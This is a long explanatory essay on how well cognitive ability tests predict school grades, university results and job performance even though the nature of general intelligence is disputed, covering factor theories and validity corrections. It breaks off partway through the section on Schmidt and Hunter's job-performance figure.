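# Predictive validity of cognitive tests and AI benchmarks without a settled theory of intelligence

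## What does it mean for a test to predict, and what is unsettled about intelligence?

A test of general cognitive ability is a set of short problems, such as vocabulary, arithmetic and pattern completion, whose combined score summarises how well a person does across all of them. Schools, armies and employers use these scores to forecast how people will do later, with some success. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) lists academic achievement, job performance, income, health and even longevity among the outcomes that the common core of these tests predicts. Yet Kovacs and Conway doubt that this common core is an ability at all. In *Process Overlap Theory* (2016), they wrote that more than a century of research had not resolved whether a general intelligence exists. A score can therefore forecast an outcome while experts dispute what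 the score measures. Similarly, developers compare AI models using benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) without an agreed theory of what a high benchmark score measures.

### The vocabulary of prediction

A correlation, written *r*, is a number between −1 and 1 for how closely two sets of measurements rise and fall together. Height and weight correlate positively in adults because taller people tend to be heavier, but there are enough exceptions to keep *r* well below 1. If two measures correlate .5, people who are one standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) above the mean on one are, on average, half a standard deviation above the mean on the other.

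Suppose a firm gives a reasoning test to 300 applicants, hires 100 of them, and a year later asks supervisors to rate their work. The test score is the predictor, and the supervisor's rating, which the firm wants to forecast, is the criterion. The correlation between the two, say .25, is the validity coefficient. The best-known validity coefficient for cognitive tests and job performance, .51, is a good deal higher than most firms would find in their own records, because it includes adjustments for two defects in this kind of data.

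One of these is imperfect reliability. Reliability is the share of the variance in a measure that is not random error. If lucky guesses and bad days account for a tenth of the variance in the firm's test scores, the test has a reliability of .90. Supervisors' ratings also contain random error, usually more than test scores do. Random error in one measure is unrelated to anything in the other, so it lowers the validity coefficient.

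The other defect is range restriction, which occurs when scores vary less among the people studied than among the people the conclusion applies to. The firm has ratings only for the 100 people it hired. If it hired mostly high scorers, it is comparing good scorers with very good ones, and the correlation will usually be lower than if it had hired all 300 applicants.

The firm's study is predictive because it tested applicants and measured their work later. If it had tested its existing staff and compared their scores with ratings already on file, the study would have been concurrent. Concurrent studies are quicker, but they cover people who have already passed a selection and gained experience on the job. With either design, a single study of 100 people gives only a rough estimate of validity. A meta-analysis pools many studies to get a more stable estimate. Given twenty studies of clerks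 with validity coefficients between .10 and .40, a meta-analyst would average the coefficients, giving larger studies more weight, and estimate how much of the variation is due to chance.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts a criterion outside the test. The firm can estimate it for the reasoning test without knowing what the test measures. The dispute about intelligence is about construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the attribute it is said to measure. A vocabulary test might forecast law school grades quite well (predictive validity) even if it is unclear whether the scores reflect verbal ability or merely the number of books in the childhood home (construct validity).

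### The positive manifold and the general factor

The table below gives the correlations among four tests from the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale in a sample of Scottish test-takers. In block design, a person arranges coloured blocks to copy a pattern, and in digit span, they repeat strings of digits from memory.

| | Vocabulary | Block design | Arithmetic | Digit span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | – | | | |
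| Block design | .45 | – | | |
| Arithmetic | .48 | .44 | – | |
| Digit span | .46 | .32 | .47 | – |

All six figures are positive, although it isn't obvious why people who know more word meanings should also be better at copying patterns with blocks. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported the same result in 1904, and hundreds of later studies have found it too. Psychologists call it the positive manifold. Kovacs and Conway consider it perhaps the most replicated finding in psychology.

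Spearman also developed factor analysis, which looks for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could reproduce such a table. A test's correlation with a factor is its loading. If only a single factor links the tests, the correlation between any two of them should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of .72 for vocabulary and arithmetic and .60 for block design and digit span reproduce all six Scottish correlations to within .04. This single factor is called the general factor, or *g*, and it usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the total variance in large and varied batteries.

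One factor rarely explains all the correlations among the tests in a battery. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for instance, correlate more strongly with each other than *g* alone would explain. Most modern models therefore add group factors for verbal ability, spatial ability and so on. These group factors also correlate positively, and *g* is the higher-level factor they share.

Kovacs and Conway point out that a general factor is a mathematical consequence of the positive manifold. There is an algebraic proof that whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, one can extract a single factor that correlates positively with every test. Extracting *g* therefore adds nothing to the finding that the correlations are positive, and the correlations are what need explaining.

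*g* summarises differences between people, not anything that goes on in one person's head. Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would still have abilities and limitations but no *g*, because there would be nobody left to differ from. They also give the example of a man called John. The correlations support the claim that if John does better than most people on vocabulary, he will probably do better than most on mental rotation. They do not support the claim that he used his general intelligence to solve both. Arthur Jensen, the most prominent modern defender of *g*, agreed on this point, writing that one could discover a process by observing a single person, but a factor only by observing several.

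The general factor also depends somewhat on which tests are analyzed. *Commenting on the "Great Debate"* (2019), a review of a journal issue on general and specific abilities, gives the example of the United States military's aptitude battery, which relies heavily on acquired knowledge and may yield a different general factor than a set of abstract reasoning tests would. But it also cites studies in which the general factors of large, diverse batteries correlated almost perfectly. The choice of tests matters most when there are only a few, as is usual in hiring, because employers can seldom give each applicant ten or twenty.

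### Four accounts of the manifold

Spearman explained the correlations by a common cause. In his account, people differ in one underlying quantity, which he compared to mental energy, and every mental test draws on it to some degree. Jensen rejected the idea that *g* is a mental process or operation and suggested that it reflects the speed of mental operations in general, which would affect every ability at once. Others have proposed the efficiency of neural transmission, working memory (the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a short time) or brain size. A common cause is appealing because it alone would explain every positive correlation in the table.

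Godfrey Thomson, a British contemporary of Spearman's, showed that this economy does not prove that a general factor exists. Spearman had found that tests can often be arranged so that their correlations fall steadily from one corner of the table to the other, with a constant ratio between columns. He called this pattern a hierarchy and took it as the signature of a general factor. *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916) gave a counterexample built from dice. Thomson defined ten imaginary tests, each scored by adding up a particular set of dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 belonged to only one test. The other 36 were each shared by several tests, but never by more than five, so nothing resembled a general factor. Thomson and his students threw the whole set 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class, and then applied Spearman's criterion. A perfect hierarchy should score 1,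 and the dice averaged 1.04 over the four pairs of columns that met Spearman's standard for inclusion.

Spearman objected that the arrangement was contrived. Thomson agreed that it was not random, but replied that this didn't matter because it would still have met Spearman's criterion. He concluded that the mathematics left open whether general ability exists. His sampling theory grew out of this work. It holds that the mind contains a great many small independent elements, which he called bonds. Each test draws on a sample of these bonds, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

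A more recent account starts from development. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, ask the reader to think of lakes. If water quality, plant life and fish stocks were all better in some lakes than in others, an ecologist would not go looking for a single lake factor, since the parts of an ecosystem support one another. Van der Maas and colleagues propose that cognitive abilities do likewise: a better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, and better strategies make more efficient use of short-term memory. They call this mutualism and borrow their equation from population biology:

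d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the level of one ability, *a*ᵢ is its rate of growth, *K*ᵢ is the limit that a person's resources (neural ones, for example) would set on it if it grew alone, and *M*ᵢⱼ is how strongly ability *j* helps ability *i*. The sum runs over all the other abilities. The first term makes growth level off at *K*ᵢ, and the second raises that ceiling in proportion to how well developed the other abilities are. The correlations arise as the abilities grow, even if the limits are independent of one another and a person with a high limit for memory is no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for language.

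Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory descends from Thomson's theory of bonds. Thomson's bonds did not correspond to particular psychological processes, and any test could draw on any of them at random. Kovacs and Conway distinguish specific processes, such as verbal or spatial ones, from executive processes, which direct attention, keep a goal in mind and suppress distractions. Tests of every kind draw on executive processes, though no single process enters into every item of every test. According to Burgoyne and colleagues (2022), all tests therefore correlate because they share executive processes, and similar tests correlate more strongly because they also share specific ones.

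The theory also differs from Thomson's in how processes combine. In Conway and colleagues' formal model, strength in one spatial process can make up for weakness in another, but not for an executive failure. A person has to meet each kind of demand separately, and the model multiplies the probabilities of doing so. Someone who would meet a problem's spatial demands 90 percent of the time but its executive demands only half the time will solve it 45 percent of the time. Weak executive processes therefore limit performance on all problems, whatever their content.

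### One correlation from several mechanisms

A small calculation shows why the correlations do not decide between these accounts. Take 1,000 mental processes, all equal in weight and independent of one another, and let each test draw at random on 500 of them. Any given process has one chance in two of entering the first test and one in two of entering the second, so on average the tests share 250. Thomson's formula for the correlation between two such totals is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the two test sizes:

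*r* = 250 / √(500 × 500) = .5

Chance makes some pairs overlap a little more than others, but about 95 pairs in 100 would correlate between .47 and .53.

Suppose instead that one common cause affects all the tests and that each test has a loading of .71 on it. The correlation between any two tests is .71 × .71, which is again .5. A researcher who saw only the table of correlations would find the same general factor in both cases, with the same loadings, accounting for half of the variance. In Thomson's model, however, that factor would be the sum of all 1,000 unrelated processes. A test that draws on 500 of them has a correlation of 500 / √(500 × 1,000), or .71, with that sum.

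Mutualism leads to the same answer in a different way. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, made the resource limits independent, and set every *M*ᵢⱼ to .05. When growth has stopped, each ability equals its own limit plus 5 percent of the sum of the other 15 abilities. Solving the 16 equations together shows that each ability is proportional to *K*ᵢ + 0.2 × (the sum of all 16 limits). Every ability depends on that sum, so any two abilities correlate. If the limits are independent and equally variable, the correlation is 1.04/2.04, or .51. The simulation gave correlations close to .5, and so did a second simulation in which the abilities did not interact but had correlated limits, as a common cause would produce. A one-factor model fitted both data sets well.

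Process overlap theory can't be written as a one-line sum like that, because its probabilities multiply, but it also implies a general factor without a general ability causing it.

The equivalence has limits. Van der Maas and colleagues note that their model matches a one-factor model exactly when all the interactions are equally strong, and that other arrangements, such as abilities that help one another in a circle, match no factor model. A sufficiently unusual table of correlations could therefore rule out a particular version of one account. But David Bartholomew, Ian Deary and Martin Lawn, who revived Thomson's model, concluded in 2009 that no statistical method can distinguish it from Spearman's. Shalizi's notebook *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010, last updated in 2025) describes a possible way to do so. A factor model with fewer factors than tests confines people's expected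 scores to a flat subspace, like a plane within a room, whereas a sampling model with more abilities than tests seems to impose no such constraint. Shalizi offers this as a suggestion for someone to work on and acknowledges that noise in the scores would blur the difference.

### Evidence from outside the correlations

The accounts differ on what should happen when something changes within a person or over time, and brain injury is the most direct case. Damage to one area can impair spatial ability and spare verbal ability, while damage to another can do the reverse. Kovacs and Conway regard this as strong evidence against a general ability, because an injury could not ruin vocabulary and spare mental rotation if both used the same ability. But Jensen and Hans Eysenck, another defender of *g*, had already used the same observations against Thomson, arguing that if every test samples widely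 from a common pool, an injury should lower performance on everything. Selective damage therefore counts against the simplest version of either theory. It is weaker evidence against Jensen's own version, in which *g* is a speed or efficiency common to many separate modules, because one module can fail while the rest run as fast as before.

Jensen's version does need the common property to exist, and the search for it has gone poorly. Kovacs and Conway describe the integrity of the brain's white matter, the tissue that connects its regions, as a promising candidate, and report that it explains about 10 percent of the variance in the general factor. Van der Maas and colleagues take the failure to find a single biological quantity equal to *g* as support for the alternatives. This is weak support, because the search would also have failed if the property exists but nobody has measured it well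 yet.

Changes between generations raise a similar difficulty. Average scores on intelligence tests rose over the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, but the gains were very uneven. Scores on abstract reasoning tests such as Raven's Progressive Matrices rose by as much as 15 IQ points in a generation, while scores on vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by two or three points in half a century. A rise in one general ability should have raised all of these scores together. Defenders of *g* reply that the gains were in specific abilities and not in *g*, which other researchers contest. The reply is consistent, but a theory that can attribute every uneven change to specific abilities is much harder to refute.

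The sampling theory also has problems. Jensen and Eysenck observed that repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, though the tasks look nearly the same, while some tests with little visible in common correlate strongly. Random sampling doesn't explain this, but process overlap theory can, since reversing digits plausibly makes executive demands that repeating them in order does not. In their 2017 review, *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas and colleagues support a rival theory but concede a point to the sampling theory. They argue that nobody seems able to construct a test that measures only one thing, so some overlap between tests is probably unavoidable, whatever else contributes to the correlations.

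Following the same people over time should be more informative, since mutualism is a theory about growth. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with higher vocabulary scores at the start gained more in abstract reasoning, and those with higher reasoning scores gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model described the changes better than a model with a general factor or one based on the older theory that people use reasoning ability to acquire knowledge. This is the best direct evidence for any of the four accounts, but it covers only two abilities on two occasions, at ages when the positive manifold has long been present. The study also didn't test models of sampling or process overlap, so it doesn't show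 whether mutualism would describe the changes better than either of them.

Genetic data leave open whether scores on different cognitive tests correlate because of a common cause or because the tests draw on overlapping processes. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* examined twelve tests and found an average genetic correlation of .45, which means that to a considerable extent the same DNA differences are associated with high scores on different tests. After the researchers statistically removed a genetic general factor, the average fell to −.07 and the positive manifold disappeared. But removing a factor extracted from a set of positive correlations tends to remove those correlations too, whatever produced them. Genes that each affect a few of many overlapping processes would give similar results.

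Process overlap theory makes the most specific claims about mechanism, so it needs more evidence to support it. Conway and colleagues acknowledge that its executive processes were at first a black box, and that attention researchers disagree about how many such processes there are and how to measure them. When they reanalysed three existing datasets, of 243, 234 and 945 people, the results did not match the predictions from their simulation of the theory. They attribute the mismatch largely to methodological problems in the earlier studies. They may be right, but new data will be needed to show it.

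Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson's theory restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point, and notes that Thomson himself disavowed any claim to describe how the mind physically works. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, agree that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but hold that they imply radically different pictures of the brain. Tredoux has a case if the models are only used to explain test scores. But they still differ over what an injury or a course of training would do, and anyone hoping to raise a person's general ability would want to know whether it is a single capacity or many separate ones.

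A score can predict many outcomes without measuring something real and general. *What Is IQ?* (Kovacs and Conway, 2019) treats IQ as an index formed from separate abilities, as a price index is formed from the prices of separate goods. If success in some job drew on a random half of the 1,000 processes in the example above, an index of this kind, a person's total across all 1,000, would correlate .71 with that success, exactly as a common cause with a loading of .71 would.

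## How well do ability tests predict school and university results?

*The Predictive Validity of Four Intelligence Tests for School Grades* (Gygi, Hagmann-von Arx and colleagues, 2017) reports that Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first intelligence test to predict how children would do at school, so that each child could go to a suitable one. Researchers have been testing how well such predictions hold ever since.

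### School grades

The largest meta-analysis of intelligence tests and school grades is by Roth and colleagues (2015), who pooled 240 samples with 105,185 pupils from elementary to high school. Gygi and colleagues report that its average observed correlation was .44, or .54 after correction for measurement error and range restriction. A school using its pupils' actual test scores, which contain measurement error, should expect a correlation closer to .44. At .44, a pupil with an above-average score has about a 65 percent chance of above-average grades, compared with 50 percent if scores and grades were unrelated.

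The correlation varied with the subject, the level of schooling and the type of test. The table gives the corrected figures from Gygi and colleagues and from Jolić Marjanović, Altaras Dimitrijević and colleagues (2021), *The Role of Strategic Emotional Intelligence in Predicting Adolescents’ Academic Achievement*.

| Grades or tests included | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and science grades | .49 |
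| Language grades | .44 |
| Elementary school | .45 |
| Middle school | .54 |
| High school | .58 |
| Verbal tests | .53 |
| Nonverbal tests | .44 |
| Tests with verbal and nonverbal parts | .60 |

Roth and colleagues suggest that younger pupils can make up for lower ability with practice because the material is easier, and that this gets harder in later years. Earlier researchers had found lower correlations at higher levels of schooling and attributed them to range restriction, since weaker pupils drop out. A later meta-analysis found no trend with grade level. In *The relative importance of intelligence and motivation as predictors of school achievement* (2018), Kriegbaum, Becker and Spinath combined 74 studies of 80,145 people that measured both intelligence and motivation. Intelligence again correlated .44 with achievement, and motivation correlated .27. Together they explained 24 percent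 of the variance, whereas intelligence alone would explain about 19 percent.

Lozano-Blasco, Quílez-Robres and colleagues found a lower average correlation of .37 across 27 studies of 42,061 people in *Types of Intelligence and Academic Performance* (2022). They included several types of intelligence, not just general ability, so their result doesn't show that the relation has weakened since 2015.

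Gygi and colleagues gave four intelligence tests to 103 Swiss children aged about nine and asked the parents for school grades three years later. Only 54 families replied. The four tests correlated between .30 and .47 with the average of the mathematics and language grades, close to the meta-analytic figure. But with 54 children, a correlation of .30 is compatible with a true value anywhere from .03 to .53. The children who stayed in the study had scored higher on two of the tests than those who left, and all who stayed had passing grades, so the ranges of test scores and grades were both narrow.

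### Why examination results give a correlation of .81

Deary, Strand and colleagues (2007) report a much higher figure in *Intelligence and educational achievement*. They followed more than 70,000 English children from a reasoning test at age 11 to the national GCSE examinations in 25 subjects at 16. General ability correlated .81 with general examination achievement. Ability at 11 accounted for 58.6 percent of the variance in mathematics, 48 percent in English and 18.1 percent in art and design, which correspond to correlations of about .77, .69 and .43.

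Five or more GCSEs at grades A* to C were an important threshold for English pupils at the time. Among children of average ability at age 11, 58 percent reached it, compared with 91 percent of those one standard deviation above average and 16 percent of those one standard deviation below.

The .81 is a correlation between latent traits, which are estimates of what several measures have in common. They leave out random error and whatever is specific to a single test or subject. A bad day in the history examination lowers one grade but hardly affects the part that all 25 subjects share. For example, if children's test scores correlate .95 with latent ability and teachers' grades correlate .60 with latent achievement, the scores and grades will correlate .81 × .95 × .60, or .46, provided that everything else in the grades is unrelated to ability. The .95 and .60 are hypothetical, but the example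 shows that Deary's .81 and Roth's .44 could both be right.

Gygi and colleagues point out that an achievement test records performance on one occasion, while teachers' grades build up over a longer period and so depend more on self-control and motivation. *Does Students’ Level of Intelligence Moderate the Relationship Between Socio-Economic Status*, a paper on German schools, cites correlations of .61 to .77 between general intelligence and standardized achievement tests. Examination results also reflect more than ability. Girls in Deary and colleagues' cohort had no advantage in general ability but did better than boys in every subject except physics, and their verbal ability did not explain the difference.

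Differences in grading standards lower the correlation further, since work that earns an A at one school may earn a B at another. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* (2025) uses data from Project TALENT, a survey that gave 59 mental tests to more than 300,000 American high school students in 1960. In the full sample, general ability correlated .35 with high school grades, and .40 once the researchers had expressed each student's grades relative to those of others at the same school.

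### University grades

The main purpose of the Project TALENT analysis was to predict college grades. In a follow-up survey five years after each class was due to finish high school, about 35,000 college graduates reported their average grades (the paper's text gives 35,446 and its tables 35,932). A general ability score based on all 59 tests correlated .27 with these grades. A score that left out 36 tests of factual information, on topics from literature to fishing, had a slightly higher correlation of .32. Correcting for range restriction and error in the grades raised this to .41.

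Specific abilities added little to the prediction of college grades. After the researchers controlled for general ability, most single tests correlated less than .10 with grades, and some correlated negatively. The clearest exception was a grammar test, in which students identified the functions of words in sentences. Mechanical reasoning had a correlation of −.14, so among students of equal general ability, those who were better at mechanical problems tended to get slightly lower grades. Mathematical knowledge did not improve the prediction, although the researchers had expected it to, as it had in earlier work on high school grades.

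Conscientiousness, the tendency to be orderly and hard-working, had a corrected correlation of .22 with college grades. An old formula in psychology multiplies ability by motivation, which implies that effort raises grades more for able students. The data gave almost no support to this, as ability predicted grades about equally well at low, middle and high levels of conscientiousness.

When the researchers used high school grades, ability and conscientiousness together to predict college grades, high school grades were the strongest predictor. With the other two held constant, a difference of one standard deviation in high school grades went with a difference of .34 standard deviations in college grades. The corresponding weights were .17 for ability and .06 for conscientiousness, and the combined prediction correlated .46 with college grades. Able students tend to earn good grades in high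 school too, so the high school record already reflects part of what an ability test predicts.

These figures come from a cohort that went to college in the 1960s and was about 95 percent white. The analysis excluded anyone who started college but did not finish, so it can't show how well ability predicts graduation. The grades were self-reported, but this is probably a smaller problem because the paper cites evidence that self-reported college grades correlate .90 with official records.

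Clearer Thinking, a website that runs its own psychological studies, found a correlation of .04 between IQ and college grades among 3,205 people, far below the other results. Clearer Thinking suggests that range restriction may be part of the reason. Range restriction can't be the main reason, because the spread of IQ would have to shrink to less than a tenth of its normal size to reduce a correlation from .40 to .04.

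### What admission tests add to school grades

American colleges do not usually give applicants intelligence tests, but many use the SAT or the ACT, whose scores depend heavily on general ability. The Project TALENT paper cites a large study by Mattern and Patterson (2013) in which SAT scores and high school grades predicted first-year college grades about equally well, with correlations of .367 and .370. The two together had a correlation of .468. High school grades explained 14 percent of the variance in first-year college grades, and the SAT explained another 8 percent.

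At the most selective colleges, test scores predict first-year grades better than high school grades do. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, analyzed the records of 14,620 students who entered several of the Ivy-Plus colleges between 2017 and 2023. The Ivy-Plus group consists of the eight Ivy League universities plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford. Test scores explained 18.6 percent of the variance in first-year grades, and high school grades explained 4.7 percent. Adding high school grades to test scores raised the share explained only to 18.9 percent.

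Among students of similar background, those with a perfect SAT score of 1600 had first-year college averages 0.43 points higher, on a four-point scale, than those with 1200. The difference between those with high school averages of 4.0 and 3.2 was less than 0.1 points. Friedman told the news site The College Fix that the team used first-year grades because they were the only ones it could compare across colleges. He said the pattern was the same in later years at the individual colleges he had checked.

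Elsewhere, high school grades have done better than test scores. In a study of Chicago public school students by Allensworth and Clark (2020), cited by Friedman and colleagues, high school grades predicted college graduation well and ACT scores barely did. At the University of California, a 2007 study found that high school grades were the better predictor, while the university's 2020 analysis found that grades and test scores together predicted better than either alone. Allensworth told The Brown Daily Herald (*SAT, ACT scores more predictive of academic success at Ivy Plus schools*, 2024) that her study covered a general population of students before colleges had selected them.

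The studies also measured different outcomes. Finishing a degree takes years of attendance and persistence, which high school grades partly reflect and a one-morning test does not. Friedman and colleagues add that grade inflation may have pushed so many strong applicants to 4.0 that grades no longer distinguish them. Differences between schools also matter. When the team compared only students from the same high school, the weight of high school grades rose by more than half, although test scores still predicted more. The Ivy-Plus results are good evidence about such colleges, but they don't show that tests predict better than school grades for students in general.

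### Why correlations shrink at selective colleges

Range restriction lowers the correlation between test scores and grades at colleges that admit mostly high scorers. Each extra 100 SAT points may still go with the same rise in grades, but the students' scores differ less. Effort, illness and choice of courses still make grades vary as much as they do at other colleges, so test scores account for a smaller share of the differences in grades.

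The U ratio, which is the standard deviation among applicants divided by the standard deviation among those studied, is used to estimate how much lower a test's correlation with later results should be among enrolled students than among applicants. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021), give a mean U ratio of 1.2 for the SAT at 174 American colleges and universities. At that ratio, a correlation of .50 among applicants becomes about .43 among enrolled students.

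This is less restriction than the colleges' average admission rate of 62 percent would suggest. If they had chosen by SAT score alone, the U ratio would have been 1.54, and the correlation of .50 would have dropped to .35. Colleges also look at school grades, essays and other material, so some low scorers get in and some high scorers do not. An analyst who inferred the U ratio from the admission rate would therefore correct too much, raising Mattern and Patterson's .367 to .52 instead of the .43 that a ratio of 1.2 gives.

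The ratio of 1.2 compares students with applicants, who have already decided that they are suited to college. Project TALENT allows a comparison with high school students in general. The standard deviation of general ability was .77 among its college graduates and 1.00 in the full sample, which gives a U ratio of 1.3.

Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that selection creates another difficulty. Applicants who get into an Ivy-Plus college with a low SAT score usually have some other strength. If that strength also helps them earn good grades, they will do better than their scores suggest, and the SAT will look less predictive than it is. Friedman and colleagues argue that the SAT can still be compared fairly with high school grades, as long as these other strengths are related to both measures in the same way. They may be right, but this is hard to verify with data that include only enrolled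 students.

### Do the tests predict examinations because they resemble them?

A vocabulary test and an English examination both reward a large vocabulary, so a correlation between them is unsurprising. Critics argue that using ability tests to predict school results is partly circular, especially since Binet and Simon built the first such test to predict them.

Tests that resemble schoolwork tend to predict grades better than tests that don't. In Roth and colleagues' data, verbal tests predicted grades better than nonverbal ones. *Cognitive Abilities and School Achievement* (2025), a study of Portuguese students, reports that verbal and numerical subtests correlated more strongly with grades in Portuguese and mathematics than spatial subtests did. In Project TALENT, the best predictors of college grades were the tests of grammar (.30), punctuation (.28) and reading comprehension (.26). The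 abstract reasoning test, which has no school content, was a weaker predictor (.16), although it was also quite unreliable in this group.

The resemblance between ability tests and schoolwork seems to account for part of the correlation, but probably not for most of it. Nonverbal tests still had a corrected correlation of .44 with grades, and ability at 11 also predicted results in art and design, where the examination looks nothing like a reasoning test. Leaving out the 36 information tests improved the forecast, but this is weaker evidence because many of those tests covered hobbies and practical knowledge, and the 23 that remained included spelling, punctuation and high school mathematics.

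Circularity does not make the forecast less accurate. A school that wants to know which pupils will struggle can use a test that resembles its examinations, and such a test may predict their results better than one that does not. The objection matters more for construct validity, because if the test and the examinations consist of similar tasks, a high correlation between them is weak evidence that the test measures intelligence.

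### Does family background explain the prediction?

Wealthier and better-educated parents can provide books, tutoring and good schools, which might raise both test scores and grades. If family background were the only link, the correlation between scores and grades would equal the product of background's correlations with each. In White's 1982 meta-analysis, socioeconomic status correlated about .25 with achievement. The product therefore couldn't exceed about .25, well below the .44 that Roth and colleagues observed. But socioeconomic status is only a rough measure of what a family provides, so this calculation doesn't rule out all family influence.

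Friedman and colleagues tested the objection more directly. Without controls for background, an SAT score 100 points higher was associated with a first-year grade average 0.166 points higher. When the team controlled for race, gender, family income, parents' college experience, type of high school and some details of the application, the difference fell to 0.105. The relation was more than a third weaker among students with similar backgrounds, but the part removed by the controls is not necessarily spurious. If a good school teaches a student to write well, both the test score and the college grades reflect a real skill, and controlling for the school removes some of that skill's contribution to the relation.

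The team also checked whether the tests underestimate disadvantaged students. If so, these students should get better college grades than others with the same scores, but they did not. At an SAT score of 1400, students from less advantaged high schools had college grade averages 0.03 lower than others, which could easily be chance, and students who were the first in their families to attend college had averages 0.07 lower. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that the SAT underpredicts their grades. It is weaker evidence about whether the SAT underestimates their preparation, since paid work or money worries could lower their grades at college.

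The essay *Should Selective College Admissions be Test-Optional?* describes SAT scores as a composite of talent, family resources, school quality and much else. Such a composite can still predict well. Strenze (2007) pooled longitudinal studies of education, occupation and income and concluded that intelligence is a powerful predictor of success, but not overwhelmingly better than parents' status or school grades. Admission to elite colleges also depends on more than scores. Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023) report in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* that children from the richest 1 percent of families are more than twice as likely to attend an Ivy-Plus college as middle-class children with comparable test scores.

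### Does schooling raise the test scores?

Test scores and school results may correlate partly because education improves test performance. Clearer Thinking cites a meta-analysis by Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), who estimated that each year of schooling adds between 1 and 5 IQ points. At 3 points a year, four additional years would add 12 points, or most of a standard deviation.

Extra years of education may raise IQ scores, which is a serious problem for studies that compare adults' IQ with their years of education. It is less serious for studies of grades within one cohort. The children in Deary and colleagues' study had all had roughly the same number of years at school by age 11, so differences in the amount of schooling can't explain much of the variation in their test scores. They also took the test five years before the examinations, so later lessons can't have affected their test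 scores.

The quality of schooling could still have mattered. A child who had excellent teaching before 11 might score higher on the test and then continue to do well at 16. The Ivy-Plus data suggest that this effect is small in that group. When Friedman and colleagues compared students from the same high school, the rise in first-year average for each 100 SAT points fell from 0.106 to 0.099, so differences between high schools accounted for very little of it. But those students had already been through highly selective admissions, and the comparison doesn't measure the effect of earlier schooling. A stricter test would compare children whose schooling differed for reasons unrelated to their ability.

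## How did Schmidt and Hunter reach a validity of .51 for job performance?

For much of the twentieth century, personnel psychologists believed that a test's validity differed from one workplace to the next. By the 1920s they had noticed that studies of the same test in the same kind of job gave different validity coefficients. A clerical test might correlate .40 with supervisors' ratings at one office and .05 at another. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) write that psychologists in the 1930s and 1940s came to believe the jobs must differ in ways too subtle for job analysts to detect. This theory, called situational specificity, implied that an employer couldn't rely on other firms' results and had to run its own study before using a test.

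Frank Schmidt and John Hunter challenged this belief in 1977. They argued that most of the variation came from artifacts, which are flaws in the studies unrelated to the jobs. The largest artifact was sampling error, the chance variation that comes from small samples. *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (Hunter and Hunter, 1984) cites a survey of more than 1,500 validity studies with an average sample of 68 people. Suppose a test has a validity of exactly .25 in every workplace and every study covers 68 people. About 95 percent of the results would fall between .03 and .47, and only about half would be statistically significant. A reviewer who took these results at face value would conclude that the test works in some places and not in others. The results spread further because studies also differ in range restriction and in the reliability of their ratings.

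Studies with larger samples should therefore agree more closely, and they do. *GATB Validities*, a chapter in a 1989 National Academy of Sciences committee report edited by Hartigan and Wigdor (National Academies Press), reviews 755 studies of one test battery. The validity of the battery's cognitive score ranged from below −.20 to above .70, and 52 percent of the studies gave a value between .11 and .30. Among the 33 studies with more than 300 people, 85 percent gave a value in that range.

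Schmidt and Hunter concluded that a test's validity in jobs that researchers have studied carries over to similar jobs that they have not, a thesis known as validity generalization. The committee accepted this thesis but estimated that some real variation between jobs remained. Hunter and Hunter went further and held that, for a given test and type of job, validity hardly varies across workplaces. If they are right, an employer can use the average of hundreds of small studies without running its own.

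### The GATB studies

The .51 comes from Hunter's analysis of the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of twelve tests ranging from vocabulary and arithmetic to finger dexterity. The United States Employment Service, which matched people with jobs, used the GATB and had spent decades checking it against people's performance at work. Hunter combined the tests into cognitive, perceptual and psychomotor scores, and treated the cognitive score as a measure of general cognitive ability. In *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, Salgado and Moscoso (2019) point out that his cognitive score counts the vocabulary and arithmetic reasoning tests twice, and they see no technical reason for this.

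Hunter analyzed 515 studies covering 38,620 workers. In 425 of them the outcome was job performance, usually a supervisor's rating, and in the other 90 it was success in training. The data were already old at the time, since about half came from the 1940s and 1950s and only a tenth from the 1970s.

Most of the studies were concurrent, meaning they tested existing staff. Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, state that all 515 were concurrent. The committee's larger collection included some predictive studies, but their validities were not consistently higher or lower than those of the concurrent studies.

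The cognitive score had an average correlation of .25 with the criterion before any correction. Salgado and Moscoso note that the committee agreed with Hunter about the observed correlations in these 515 studies, so the dispute is about how he adjusted them.

### From .25 to .46

Hunter first corrected for random error in the supervisors' ratings. If *r* is the observed correlation and *r*ᵧᵧ is the reliability of the criterion, the correction is:

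corrected *r* = *r* / √*r*ᵧᵧ

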